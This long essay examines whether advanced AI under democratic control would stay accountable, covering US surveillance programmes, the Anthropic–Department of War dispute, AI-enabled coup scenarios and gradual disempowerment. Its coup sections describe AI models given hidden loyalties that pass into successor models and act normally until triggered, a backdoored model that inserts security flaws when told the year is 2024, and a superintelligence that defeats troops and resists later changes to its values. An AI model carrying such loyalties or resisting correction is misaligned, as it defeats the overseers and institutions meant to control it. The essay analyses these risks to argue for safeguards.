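In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists documents revealing that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Three months earlier the director of national intelligence had told the Senate that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. An appeals court ruled in May 2015 that Section 215 of the Patriot Act did not authorise the programme. The next month Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which left the records with the phone companies, and bulk collection ended that November. A federal oversight board had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation, so the country apparently lost little by ending it.

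President Bush secretly authorised the NSA to intercept some Americans' international communications without the warrants that FISA required, and Justice Department lawyers secretly declared this lawful. The *New York Times* revealed the programme in December 2005. Congress responded in 2008 by legalising much of what the NSA had been doing, under a new part of FISA called Section 702.

### Searches under Section 702

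Section 702 lets the US government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. ACLU and CDT say it has nearly 300,000 targets and collects hundreds of millions of communications a year. These include messages from many Americans in touch with the targets. FBI agents can search the collection for an American's name without a warrant.

In 2023 the US government released a court opinion describing more than 278,000 improper FBI searches. Agents had looked up people arrested at protests after the police killing of George Floyd, and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. By then the FBI had tightened its procedures, and its searches for Americans fell from as many as 3.4 million in the year to November 2021 to about 57,000 in the year to November 2023. Congress wrote stricter rules into law in 2024, but a proposal to require warrants failed in the House on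 a 212–212 vote. A federal judge later ruled that the Constitution generally requires warrants for such searches.

The law was due to lapse for the first time on 12 June 2026, after a failed House vote (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight*). A lapse would not have stopped the surveillance, because a court approves the collection once a year and it can continue until that approval runs out (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). Companies would still have had to hand over the communications. The government says more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on these communications, which helps to explain why few politicians want to end the programme altogether.

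### Buying data without a warrant

The US government can also buy data it would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. Phone apps and websites record where people go and what they read, and data brokers compile and sell these records. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires a warrant, court order or subpoena for certain data held by communications companies, but it doesn't cover brokers. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* that police need a warrant to demand seven days of a phone's location history, but intelligence officials maintain that the ruling doesn't apply to data that anyone can buy.

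According to the ACLU and CDT, the Defense Intelligence Agency admitted in January 2021 that it had been buying location data from American smartphones for two and a half years. Its analysts needed only their own agency's approval to search the data. Military customers also bought data from a company whose code was inside a weather app and a popular Muslim prayer app. Other buyers have included the FBI, the tax authorities and immigration agencies. Nobody has published how many people were affected, but some of the products cover hundreds of millions of phones.

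Journalists and Senator Ron Wyden uncovered much of this from 2020 onwards. The House passed a bill to ban such purchases in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. The exposure has led to some embarrassment and a few internal policies, but the practice remains legal.

AI makes the purchases more dangerous. A list of places an unnamed phone has visited is of little use until someone identifies the owner. Analysts could do this for a few suspects, but AI can do it for everyone in the dataset and combine the results with social media posts and browsing records.

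### AI in immigration enforcement

The clearest current American examples come from immigration enforcement. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) listed Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting, a tool that helps agents choose whom to pursue, in its 2025 inventory of AI uses. Customs and Border Protection analyses drivers' travel patterns on a large scale and flags "suspicious" vehicles for agents to stop and search. Since 2025, agents have used a phone app to photograph people in the street and compare their faces with government records. Illinois and Chicago allege in a lawsuit that agents have used the app this way more than 100,000 times.

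The government bases these programmes on its ordinary powers to enforce immigration and customs law, most of which Congress granted before such tools existed. The public learned of them through official inventories, leaked emails and reporters. The programmes also make mistakes, as similar tools have elsewhere in American policing. The ACLU and CDT count at least 12 people whom police wrongfully arrested because of a false facial-recognition match.

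The State Department has used AI to search foreign students' social media for signs of sympathy with terrorists. In March 2025 immigration agents arrested Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish student who had co-written an article criticising her university's response to the war in Gaza. A judge released her after about six weeks, and in September another judge ruled that the policy of arresting and deporting foreign students for such opinions violated the First Amendment. AI may have contributed little to the arrests, since officials testified that most of the names they investigated came from a private website. But the case shows how a government might use a list of people who disagree with it, and that a court can respond within months when an arrest is public.

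### Anthropic and the Department of War

In early 2026 Anthropic and the American government disagreed about whether existing law limited military AI enough. The Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, already used Anthropic's model Claude for intelligence analysis and operational planning. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January Secretary of War Pete Hegseth directed that AI contracts should allow "any lawful use", according to the court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused.

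In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that requiring AI use to be "lawful" was not enough because the law had not caught up with AI. His main example was the purchase of Americans' data without a warrant. He considered current AI too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, though he did not rule them out forever. He said the Department had turned down an offer of joint research to make AI more reliable.

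Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* includes a statement from a Pentagon spokesman, who said the Department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. The two sides seem to have meant different things by mass surveillance. Tapping every American's phone without a warrant would be illegal, but buying everyone's location history and analysing it with AI may not be.

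On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a "supply chain risk". Amodei had said that the government reserved this label for foreign adversaries and had never applied it to an American company. The Department cancelled its contracts, barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor and ordered its own staff to remove Claude within 180 days. Because the Department had relied on two laws, Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August a judge in California set aside one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, ruling that Hegseth had not exceeded his powers under procurement law or the Constitution.

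On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought on 20 November that the court probably would, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Unless it does, the exclusion stands under the law that the Washington court considered.

A democratic argument for the government's position is that the president, unlike Anthropic, is elected. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that the Department cannot rely on a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses of its product. This is a good reason to let the Department choose another supplier, as Amodei accepted it could, but a weaker reason to stop other contractors from working with Anthropic.

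It is hard to imagine a Chinese company publicly refusing its army's demands, suing the defence minister and winning in one of two courts. But American courts have been cautious. In April the Washington court refused to suspend the designation, citing the "active military conflict" with Iran, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The restrictions also came from a private contract, not a law, and the Department could look for a less scrupulous supplier. Anthropic's limit on surveillance protects only Americans, and Amodei supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, so people in other countries would have gained no privacy even if Anthropic had won on every point.

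### Israel and the Palestinians

Israel elects its governments, but Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank have no vote in those elections. In April 2024 two Israeli news outlets, *+972 Magazine* and Local Call, cited six anonymous intelligence officers in reporting that the army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Some of the officers said they spent about 20 seconds checking a name before approving a strike, although the army knew the system was wrong about one time in ten. The army denied that it used AI to identify militants and described the system as a database that helped analysts cross-check intelligence.

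The same outlets and the *Guardian* reported in August 2025 that Israeli military intelligence had been storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers since 2022. The army acted under its military powers, and Palestinians could not vote out the people responsible. Israel's free press had exposed the practice, but the main response came from a foreign company. Microsoft cut off some of the services involved seven weeks after the report, by which time the intelligence unit had reportedly moved the data.

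### How severe were these abuses?

Most people whose phone records the NSA collected never noticed any effect on their lives. China detained about a million people in Xinjiang, perhaps one in twelve of the region's Uyghurs and other Muslims. The United Nations human rights office concluded in 2022 that China may have committed crimes against humanity there. The American programmes covered more people, but China's actions in Xinjiang did far more harm to each person and ruined far more lives.

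Other American abuses were more severe than the phone records programme, though smaller in scale than those in Xinjiang. The FBI's COINTELPRO destroyed careers and marriages, and an FBI informer supplied the floor plan for the police raid that killed the Black Panther leader Fred Hampton in 1969. At the start of 2026 the United States held about 70,000 people in immigration detention. Many of them could at least hire a lawyer, petition a judge and speak to reporters, though the process often failed them.

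Lavender is harder to compare with Xinjiang. If the officers' account is accurate, a democracy's AI contributed directly to killing people after a few seconds' checking. Israel used Lavender in a war that followed an attack in which Hamas and its allies killed about 1,200 people, whereas China built its system to control its own citizens in peacetime. The war does not excuse careless killing, but it makes Lavender weak evidence of how Israel would use AI in peacetime or how China would use it in a war.

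China's abuses also became public, through satellite images, leaked police files and the testimony of people who escaped. Chinese newspapers could not investigate the abuses, and no court in China ordered the camps to close. China closed or converted many camps after an international outcry, but hundreds of thousands of people have since gone to prison with long sentences.

### Is the United States becoming less able to correct itself?

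V-Dem's 2026 report reclassified the United States as an electoral democracy and lowered its liberal democracy ranking from 20th to 51st in the world. The main reason was that power had rapidly concentrated in the presidency, while Congress did much less to check it. V-Dem also recorded declines in civil rights and free expression, but not in the quality of elections.

Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, is less pessimistic. It still classifies the United States as "Free", with a score of 81 out of 100, compared with 9 for China. In 2026 it lowered the US score from 84, citing a dominant executive and a dysfunctional legislature, pressure on free speech, and weaker safeguards against corruption.

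Some political scientists distrust such ratings because they depend on experts' judgement. Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2024 that more objective measures, such as how often governments lose elections, showed little worldwide decline in democracy, and that experts might have become more pessimistic. V-Dem's researchers replied that they found little evidence of this in their data, and that a government can undermine democracy without changing the measures that Little and Meng prefer. Academics also tend to lean left, which could make them rate the country more harshly under a Republican president. That might explain part of the difference between a fall of 31 places and a loss of 3 points, but the two organisations agree on the direction and largely on the reasons.

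The decline matters because Congress and independent watchdogs did much to correct earlier abuses. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside government departments. He also removed three members of the oversight board that had examined the phone records programme, which left the board with too few members to function. The courts and the press are still active, as the cases of the foreign students and Anthropic show.

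### Would correction come in time?

| American programme | Began | Became public | Main correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| COINTELPRO | 1956 | 1971 | Ended in 1971; new rules in 1976 and 1978 |
| Bulk phone records | 2001 | 2013 | Ended in 2015 |
| Warrantless wiretaps | 2001 | 2005 | Largely legalised in 2008 |
| FBI searches of Section 702 data | 2008 | 2013 | Tighter rules from 2021 to 2024, but no warrant requirement in the statute |
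| Purchases of location data | By 2018 | 2020 | None in federal law |

COINTELPRO and the collection of phone records each lasted about 14 or 15 years, mostly in secret. After they became public, the US government ended COINTELPRO within weeks and bulk collection within two and a half years. Britain has been slower. Its undercover police began infiltrating political groups in 1968 and eventually spied on more than 1,000, but a public inquiry opened only in 2015. Such programmes may last even longer on average than these cases suggest, because nobody can count the ones that are still secret.

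There may be less time to correct abuses of AI. Amodei thinks another year or two of progress at the current rate may be enough to produce extremely powerful AI, and he points out that Congress can take several years to pass a law. If a secret abuse lasts 14 years on average and has the same chance of ending each year, the chance that it ends within three years is only about 19 per cent. If a government could use those three years to make itself impossible to remove, the correction would usually come too late. Past abuses left in place the elections and courts that could later correct them.

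People who sued over secret surveillance have also struggled to get courts to hear their cases. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was likely to intercept their communications. Snowden's documents appeared less than four months later. He was one of about 1.4 million people with top-secret clearance, any of whom might have decided to tell the public what the government was doing. If AI could do most of these people's work, far fewer people would know enough to leak anything.

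Governments could design AI systems to be easier to supervise than human spies. Software can keep a complete record of every search, and inspectors could review those records with their own AI. Amodei proposes requiring autonomous weapons to respond to court orders and legislation, and he wants Congress to ban their use inside the country. He would also guarantee that anyone facing government action has access to AI as capable as the government's. Members of Congress introduced a bill to close the data-broker loophole in 2021, and Amodei proposed closing it again five years later.

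## Would advanced AI controlled from a democracy stay under democratic control?

A democratic country could win a race to advanced AI and then stop being a democracy. Voters could still replace the governments that ran COINTELPRO and the phone records programme, but people who controlled very powerful AI might be able to prevent that. A small group could seize power suddenly, or the companies that build the technology could end up making decisions that belong to elected governments. Citizens could also lose their influence gradually while elections went on as before.

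### A sudden seizure of power

The researcher Tom Davidson told 80,000 Hours that more than 200 military coups succeeded worldwide in the second half of the twentieth century, mostly outside mature democracies. In a country used to elections, most of the people needed for a coup would probably refuse to help, but AI could make their help unnecessary.

In *AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe several ways AI could help a small group take over. A leader could openly demand AI systems that obey one person. For instance, a president might insist on drones that follow the commander-in-chief, without a soldier's duty to refuse clearly illegal orders.

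AI could also be secretly loyal to someone at the top of the company that develops it. Hundreds of people currently help to develop a leading model, so anyone who tampered with it would risk discovery. Once AI does most of the research, that person could order it to build this loyalty into the next model without other people's help. That model would help to build later ones and could pass the loyalty on, including to systems that the army and the civil service buy. Each of them would behave normally until it had a chance to help that person.

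Researchers at Anthropic have made a crude version of this. Their model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. Testers who don't know what triggers such behaviour may never see it. Davidson thought the models of the time weren't clever enough to keep up a sophisticated deception. But he expects hidden loyalties to be easier to produce than accidental secret goals, because skilled people would be working to install and conceal the loyalties.

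Exclusive access to the best AI would help plotters even if the AI had no special loyalty to them. Davidson expects that the computers used to develop a superhuman model could then run hundreds of millions of copies of it. A leader who secretly diverted 1 per cent of this computing power would have the equivalent of a million brilliant people planning how to take over. Nobody else would have comparable help in planning a defence.

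Heads of state, generals and company leaders would each start with different advantages.

| | Head of state | General | Company leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main advantage | Legal authority over the army and much of the government | Direct command of weapons and troops | Control over how the AI is built, and first use of it |
| Main obstacle | Courts, the legislature and officials who refuse illegal orders | Rival commanders and no claim to be the lawful ruler | No army, and a government that can seize the datacentres |
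| Likely method | Demand obedient AI, then remove checks one at a time | Take over automated forces | Hide loyalties in systems that the government buys |

An elected leader can probably get furthest toward unchecked power without doing anything obviously illegal. Davidson's example is Venezuela, which had been a fairly healthy democracy for 40 years when Hugo Chávez won power with a mandate for socialist reform. Over the next 10 to 20 years, nearly all the checks on the government disappeared. AI could speed this up, since a president could replace reluctant officials with software and describe each change as a way to save money.

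A company leader has more technical control over the AI than a president or a general, but would have to keep a plan to seize power secret until the AI was running much of the army. The alternative, building a private force of robots, would be hard to hide. Generals already have weapons but depend on others for the AI. A president and a company leader who worked together would be especially dangerous, because the president commands the army and the company leader has technical control over the AI.

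### How few people command the leading models?

At Anthropic, seven people have a majority of the votes on general shareholder matters. When the company filed to sell shares to the public, Wise (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO Live* that Amodei and six others would hold 50.1 per cent of the voting power through a single special share. The filing created five classes of common stock and put only one on sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). But a separate trust elects most of the board. Popular AI (2026) observes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that this structure could protect long-term research from investors who want quicker profits, but also leaves decisions about safety and acceptable uses to a small group.

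Similarly, Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held most of the votes at Google's parent company, as Mark Zuckerberg has at Meta, and a non-profit foundation appoints the board of OpenAI's business. All these arrangements determine who can dismiss the managers, but not who can give orders to an unreleased model at a given moment, which matters more for a coup.

Unreleased models are becoming more important. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources, who said that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. The sources described debates in November about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, with some staff arguing that the companies should stop training new ones. One proposal is to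 keep the most capable AI inside the companies and sell outsiders products that use it.

Keeping a dangerous model away from criminals and terrorists may be sensible, but it also creates the exclusive access that *AI-enabled Coups* warns about. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company is responsible for how it uses models itself. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Neither reply explains who outside the company would know if a senior employee misused an internal model. The companies could reduce this danger without releasing the models, for example by letting government inspectors see records of internal use.

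A California law that took effect in January 2026 goes a little way towards this. It requires the largest developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and send the state summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of AI. It also protects employees who raise the alarm. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers dangers such as mass deaths and AI that escapes its developer's control, but doesn't mention a seizure of power. *Don’t Tread on Me*, from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argues that AI will undermine democratic accountability unless federal law restores it.

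A government could also take over the leading project. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what should happen if the first organisation to build AGI might become, in effect, a world government. It argues that a project led by governments would be better than one led by a company, because company boards were not designed to govern political power and have never been tested at it. A chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it once the AI was powerful enough. Even if the board kept control, power would belong to the largest shareholders.

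But the same note points out that a government can watch a company and take control of it by force, while no one inside the country can do the same to the government's own project. Nationalisation would therefore make a coup by a company leader less likely but a takeover by the president easier. Forethought suggests that several democracies run a project jointly, so that the others could object if one became more authoritarian.

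The United States has so far chosen something much looser. On 4 October 2026, after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Its leaders include Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law (Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*). It is meant to coordinate federal efforts so that the country leads in AI, but Trump has not said what powers it will have or who will oversee it, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it will consult consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups as well as AI companies. The force could become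 a public check on the companies or a way for a president to get hold of their best models, but too little is known about its powers to tell yet.

### What if the state no longer needs its citizens?

Democracy could also fade without anyone seizing power. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that governments, markets and culture have served people reasonably well partly because they depended on human work. If AI replaced that work, these institutions might gradually serve people less well, even if every AI system did exactly what its operator wanted.

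David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, applied this argument to democracy in an interview with Wiblin. He thinks liberal democracy spread mainly because countries with free, educated citizens had stronger economies and armies. A state that taxes AI companies and fights with drones would no longer have this reason to treat people well. Its citizens would depend on government payments and could do little to influence the government except campaign for more.

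Duvenaud expects governments to find all this campaigning hard to tolerate. Protests are manageable today because most people have jobs to go to. If 30 or 40 per cent of the population had unlimited free time, and AI to help them organise, they could block the roads every day. Governments would be tempted to restrict protest, and would no longer have to worry that restricting movement would keep people from work. Citizens might also want to silence one another, since under fixed payments one group's gain could be another's loss. Duvenaud concedes that this last argument is weaker if people can campaign together for larger payments for everyone.

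Rose Hadshar described to Qureshi how elections in the United States might continue but matter less. In her scenario, small groups inside the parties choose the candidates with the help of biased AI from large technology companies, so every serious candidate approves of what those companies are doing. The candidates compete to offer the most generous handouts, and voters are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what people believe.

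In the most detailed reply, *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) expect voters who lose their jobs to demand redistribution, and to get it because there would be so many of them. They also expect people with money to remain the main customers, so the economy would continue to produce what those people wanted even if AI did most of the work.

Goldstein and Salib also reject the comparison with oil states. The original theory of such states applied to governments that live on income from abroad and need only a few people to collect it. If citizens own the AI, the government has to tax them, and they could threaten to stop production as workers now threaten to strike. Even if one company owned all the AI, the majority could vote to take its wealth. Goldstein and Salib accept that politics might be very different if the government owned a single AI system than if several companies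 competed or millions of people owned capable models.

Their reply works well as long as elected governments can enforce their decisions. A government would find it much harder to take the wealth of a company that runs the army's drones than that of an oil company. Owners who wanted to stop production would also need a way to do it while AI guarded the datacentres. Norway's police and soldiers would probably refuse to help anyone steal its oil wealth, but automated forces might not refuse.

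An older argument about democracy has the same weakness. Goldstein and Salib discuss a model by the economists Acemoglu and Robinson in which the rich give the poor the vote because they fear a revolution. Promising to share wealth isn't enough, because the rich could break the promise once the danger passed, but the right to vote is hard to withdraw. If AI made revolution impossible, the rich would have less reason to extend democracy or keep it. Goldstein and Salib answer that new technology might also give ordinary people powerful weapons, which could preserve their leverage but would be a rather frightening way to do so.

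Rivalry between countries could make all this worse. Duvenaud worries more about competitive pressure on whichever party wins than about any particular party. Politicians may promise to keep humans in charge, then find that they can't do so without falling behind a rival that doesn't. A democracy in a close race with an autocracy may therefore become more like it. With a secure lead, a democracy could keep slower human procedures, but it might not, because the lead would also make the people in charge of the AI more powerful.

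### The "strong default" argument

An online essay, *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, goes further and argues that it hardly matters which country builds superintelligence (ASI) first. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Liberal democracy depends on a balance of power in which individual bad actors can't do too much damage.
2. Whoever controls an aligned superintelligence could defeat any opposition, including their own country's army.
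3. By default, a small group will control the first superintelligence.
4. Liberal democracy would then survive only if that group allowed it.
5. By strong default, therefore, the result will be a global dictatorship in practice, whether a democracy or a totalitarian state gets there first.

In the essay's scenario, DARPA, an American military research agency, builds the first superintelligence, and the head of the project decides to seize power. If the president sends troops to capture the datacentres, the AI defeats them. If Congress orders the agency to hand over control, the agency can refuse.

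The last step is the weakest, because a group that could end democracy might choose to keep it, out of principle or because it had little to gain from ruling everyone. But people whose freedom depended on one group's goodwill would not really control the government, even if they voted every four years. They might still be much better off than the subjects of an active tyrant, depending on the character of whoever had the power.

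If the argument is sound, democratic and authoritarian control of advanced AI would differ only in which small group held power. Courts, elections and a free press would protect nobody unless that group chose to respect them, which would be a serious problem for the claim that authoritarian control would be worse.

### Would one group really have that much power?

A critical comment on the essay argues that a messy contest between many powers is more likely. Dozens of serious organisations in rival countries are developing AI, and members of any one of them could defect, leak an illegitimate plan or sabotage it. The United States had overwhelming military superiority in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but could not use it to establish stable governments. Nuclear weapons also did not lead to tyranny, though people might have predicted that they would.

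These comparisons help less than they seem to. America struggled in Afghanistan because it needed Afghans to govern, inform and fight for it, and nuclear weapons can't police a city, but AI might do the governing and policing itself. Whistleblowers are a better safeguard, but only while the project employs enough people.

Goldstein and Salib raise a related objection to the dominant institution that *AGI and Lock-in* assumes. They point out that no such institution has ever existed, and that democracies divide power partly to prevent one. They also see no obvious reason why the many groups in a free society would agree to create one. This is a strong objection to the idea that everyone might consent, but a coup would not require consent.

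AI might instead improve slowly. The essay accepts that democracy might survive if control of AI were widely spread at every stage and no new generation could overpower all the copies of the previous one. To estimate roughly when the second condition would fail, suppose one project has a share *s* of the world's AI computing power, and its new model is *k* times as effective per unit of computing power as everyone else's models. If strength simply adds up, the project outmatches all the others combined when *k* is greater than (1 − *s*)/*s*. With 10 per cent of the computing power, its model would have to be more than nine times as effective; with 25 per cent, more than three times; and with 40 per cent, more than one and a half times.

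Even this assumes that all the others would unite against the leader, which rivals often fail to do. But a more effective model would still need factories, weapons and electricity. The same critical commenter thinks a godlike AI with physical power far beyond that of the present United States would take perhaps 5 to 15 years to arrive, which would give democracies time to adapt. A mere "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would still depend on its host country for electricity and staff. This argument seems right about an open revolt, but it is less reassuring about hidden loyalties, which could stay dormant until the army and the power stations also relied on AI.

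Giving everyone a powerful model would make coups harder, but it would also make terrorism easier. *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, which builds on the "strong default" argument, lists terrorism alongside coups and permanent dictatorships among the dangers that would remain even if developers solved alignment. A compromise would be to give the best models to courts, legislatures, opposition parties and several independent companies, without publishing them for anyone to download.

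Balanced access might not be enough if AI can change what voters want. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* argues that a superintelligence could easily manipulate public opinion without breaking any law, and that democracy would then lose its substance. Voters with trustworthy AI advisers might resist manipulation. Hadshar also told Qureshi that AI could make the majority more powerful by helping it coordinate much faster than it can today.

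### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Developers could train AI to refuse to help with a coup, as a conscientious soldier would. *AI-enabled Coups* recommends clear rules against such help, audits for hidden loyalties, and security strong enough that nobody can secretly retrain the system.

The "strong default" essay discusses a more ambitious version, in which the superintelligence protects democracy and disobeys anyone who threatens civil liberties. Laws might require developers to make their training public and steer the AI towards these values while the developers are still too weak to resist inspection. But the AI would have to resist later attempts to change these values, or a usurper could remove them. Nobody could then correct a mistake the developers had made, and a rule that protected today's institutions forever might block a better form of government.

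An AI that only refuses to take part in a coup is less risky than one that fights for democracy. If thousands of drones stay on the ground during a coup, humans still have to settle the dispute, and they can do so in the ordinary way. Changing the AI's rules could require the consent of the legislature and the courts as well as the president. Some cases would still be hard to judge, because both sides in a constitutional crisis usually claim that the law supports them. But refusal in the clearest cases would restore much of the protection that soldiers have provided in the past by disobeying orders.

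Many safeguards also help one powerful group against another. Hadshar points out that audits for hidden loyalties could stop a company from staging a coup, but would also stop a well-meaning one from secretly building in a way to disable its AI if the government abused it. Government oversight of AI companies has the opposite effect. A democracy would therefore need protections against abuse by both companies and the government, such as audits whose results go to the legislature and the courts as well as the executive.

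### Are democracies better placed to protect themselves?

Democracies have an important advantage because rival politicians expect to take turns in office. A party that builds an army of drones loyal to the president has to consider what its opponents would do with them after the next election. That gives both sides a reason to accept limits while neither knows who will win. A dictator has no such reason. He would want to check his AI for hidden loyalties to others, perhaps very thoroughly, but he would be very unlikely to design it to disobey him. The CCP's control over Chinese technology companies may make a coup by a company leader less likely there than in the United States, but it protects the party's rule rather than the public.

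Democracies also have separate institutions that could use AI to watch one another. A Chinese court with excellent AI would still answer to the Communist Party, whereas an American court with the same AI might discover an illegal programme and order the government to stop it. Companies can also resist the government, though its treatment of Anthropic may discourage other suppliers from building AI that refuses the army's orders.

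A Forethought note proposes spreading the power further through a joint project of democracies. Members would have fixed, weighted votes, so that none could gain control by rapidly creating new citizens, including digital ones. Like the first agreement for the satellite organisation Intelsat, the arrangement would expire after some years. Members could then design a better one with the help of advanced AI. Countries outside the project would receive large benefits and credible promises that nobody would violate their sovereignty. The note presents these ideas as only weakly held. The United States would have to give up some control over a technology in which it leads.

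These protections work best if they are in place before the AI is so powerful that whoever controls it could ignore them. Audits, negotiations between allies, and laws that both parties can accept all take time. A government that believes a rival is only months behind will be tempted to postpone them until it has won the race, but by then they would need the consent of whoever commanded the AI.

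## How much depends on the character of whoever rules?

If nothing could restrain the people who controlled advanced AI, everyone else's future would depend on what those people wanted. Authoritarian control could then be worse because autocracies tend to put crueller people in charge, or because they do less to restrain and remove cruel rulers. There is much better evidence for the second explanation.

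### Malevolent traits

Psychologists describe malevolent people mainly in terms of four traits. Psychopathy combines boldness and impulsiveness with callousness and a lack of guilt. Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance and a constant need for admiration. Machiavellian people manipulate and deceive others for their own ends, and sadists take pleasure in other people's suffering. People high in one of these traits tend to be high in the others.

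The traits vary in degree, and mild forms are common. Many people flatter their bosses or enjoy seeing a political opponent embarrassed. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) reserves the word "malevolent" for people with very high levels of at least some of the traits, such as those who enjoy watching torture or would kill old friends to secure their own power. Such people are rare. About 1 per cent of adults would reach the usual clinical threshold for psychopathy, although estimates from looser questionnaires are several times higher.

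Psychologists usually measure the traits with questionnaires and interviews, and a clever person can lie in both. The standard checklist for psychopathy also mixes cruelty, manipulation and lack of guilt with impulsiveness and poor planning. A cruel person with excellent self-control may be more dangerous in politics than a cruel and reckless one. The self-controlled person is also less likely to go to prison, where researchers find many of their subjects, so the most dangerous people may never be diagnosed.

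Althaus and Baumann argue that malevolent people are more likely than others to reach high office, and that advanced technology would make them far more dangerous once they hold it. Narcissistic and Machiavellian people often crave power and fame, and a willingness to lie and betray can help them succeed. Stalin turned on his old comrades and gave detailed instructions for torturing people. According to his minister Albert Speer, Hitler repeatedly watched a film of the executions of men who had plotted to kill him.

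Even these rulers needed helpers, faced foreign enemies and eventually died. If AI removed those limits, a merely selfish ruler would have little reason to make others suffer, but a sadist would want to, and nobody could intervene.

Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that the evidence linking such leaders to lasting harm is fairly weak. Historians may look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm, and extremist ideas or political chaos may explain more of the harm than personality does. But Althaus and Baumann also point to autocrats such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power and used it much better.

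The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken avoided the problem of hindsight by studying 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accidents. The timing of such deaths is mostly chance, so any unusual change in economic growth afterwards probably comes from the change of leader. Growth did change, mainly in autocracies, and most where the leader had faced few constraints. Economic growth doesn't measure cruelty, but the result suggests that a leader's personal qualities matter more where fewer people can overrule them. *Why Leaders Fight* similarly argues that who holds office does a lot to determine when countries go to war, within the limits set by political institutions and the international system.

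### Do elections keep malevolent people out?

Nobody has properly compared the personalities of democratic and authoritarian rulers. *A scoping review of research literature* (Smith, Hachen and colleagues, 2025) found 40 studies of these traits in real politicians. Half focused on the United States, and most of the rest covered other Western democracies. Few politicians will take a personality test, so 80 per cent of the studies relied at least partly on other people's ratings.

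The largest relevant comparison is between different kinds of elected politician. In *The peculiar personality of strongmen*, Nai and Toros (2020) used ratings of 157 candidates in 81 elections between 2016 and 2019, given by more than 1,800 scholars. They picked out 14 successful right-wing candidates whom observers often describe as autocratic, including Vladimir Putin, Donald Trump, Narendra Modi and Viktor Orbán. The table shows the average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 4.

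| | 14 "autocrats" | All other candidates | Other right-wing candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 3.05 | 2.15 | 2.55 |
| Narcissism | 3.39 | 2.77 | 2.99 |
| Machiavellianism | 2.83 | 2.18 | 2.45 |

The differences are large, but they may partly reflect the raters' opinions. The scholars leaned slightly to the left, and nearly half of the gap in psychopathy disappears when the autocrats are compared only with other right-wing candidates. An average of about six scholars rated each candidate, using two questions per trait. They also already knew about the harsh political behaviour that was the reason for calling these candidates autocrats. Agreement among experts can also be low, as it was on most traits when seven Belgian political experts rated Trump's personality.

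If the ratings are roughly right, they give little reason to think that elections select for good character. All 14 politicians were elected, and the study covers only countries with competitive elections, so it includes nobody from China or North Korea. Emmanuel Macron, whom Nai and Toros do not count as an autocrat, scored above 3.5 for narcissism, as Putin did. Nai and Toros also cite earlier evidence that candidates with higher psychopathy ratings tend to attract more votes.

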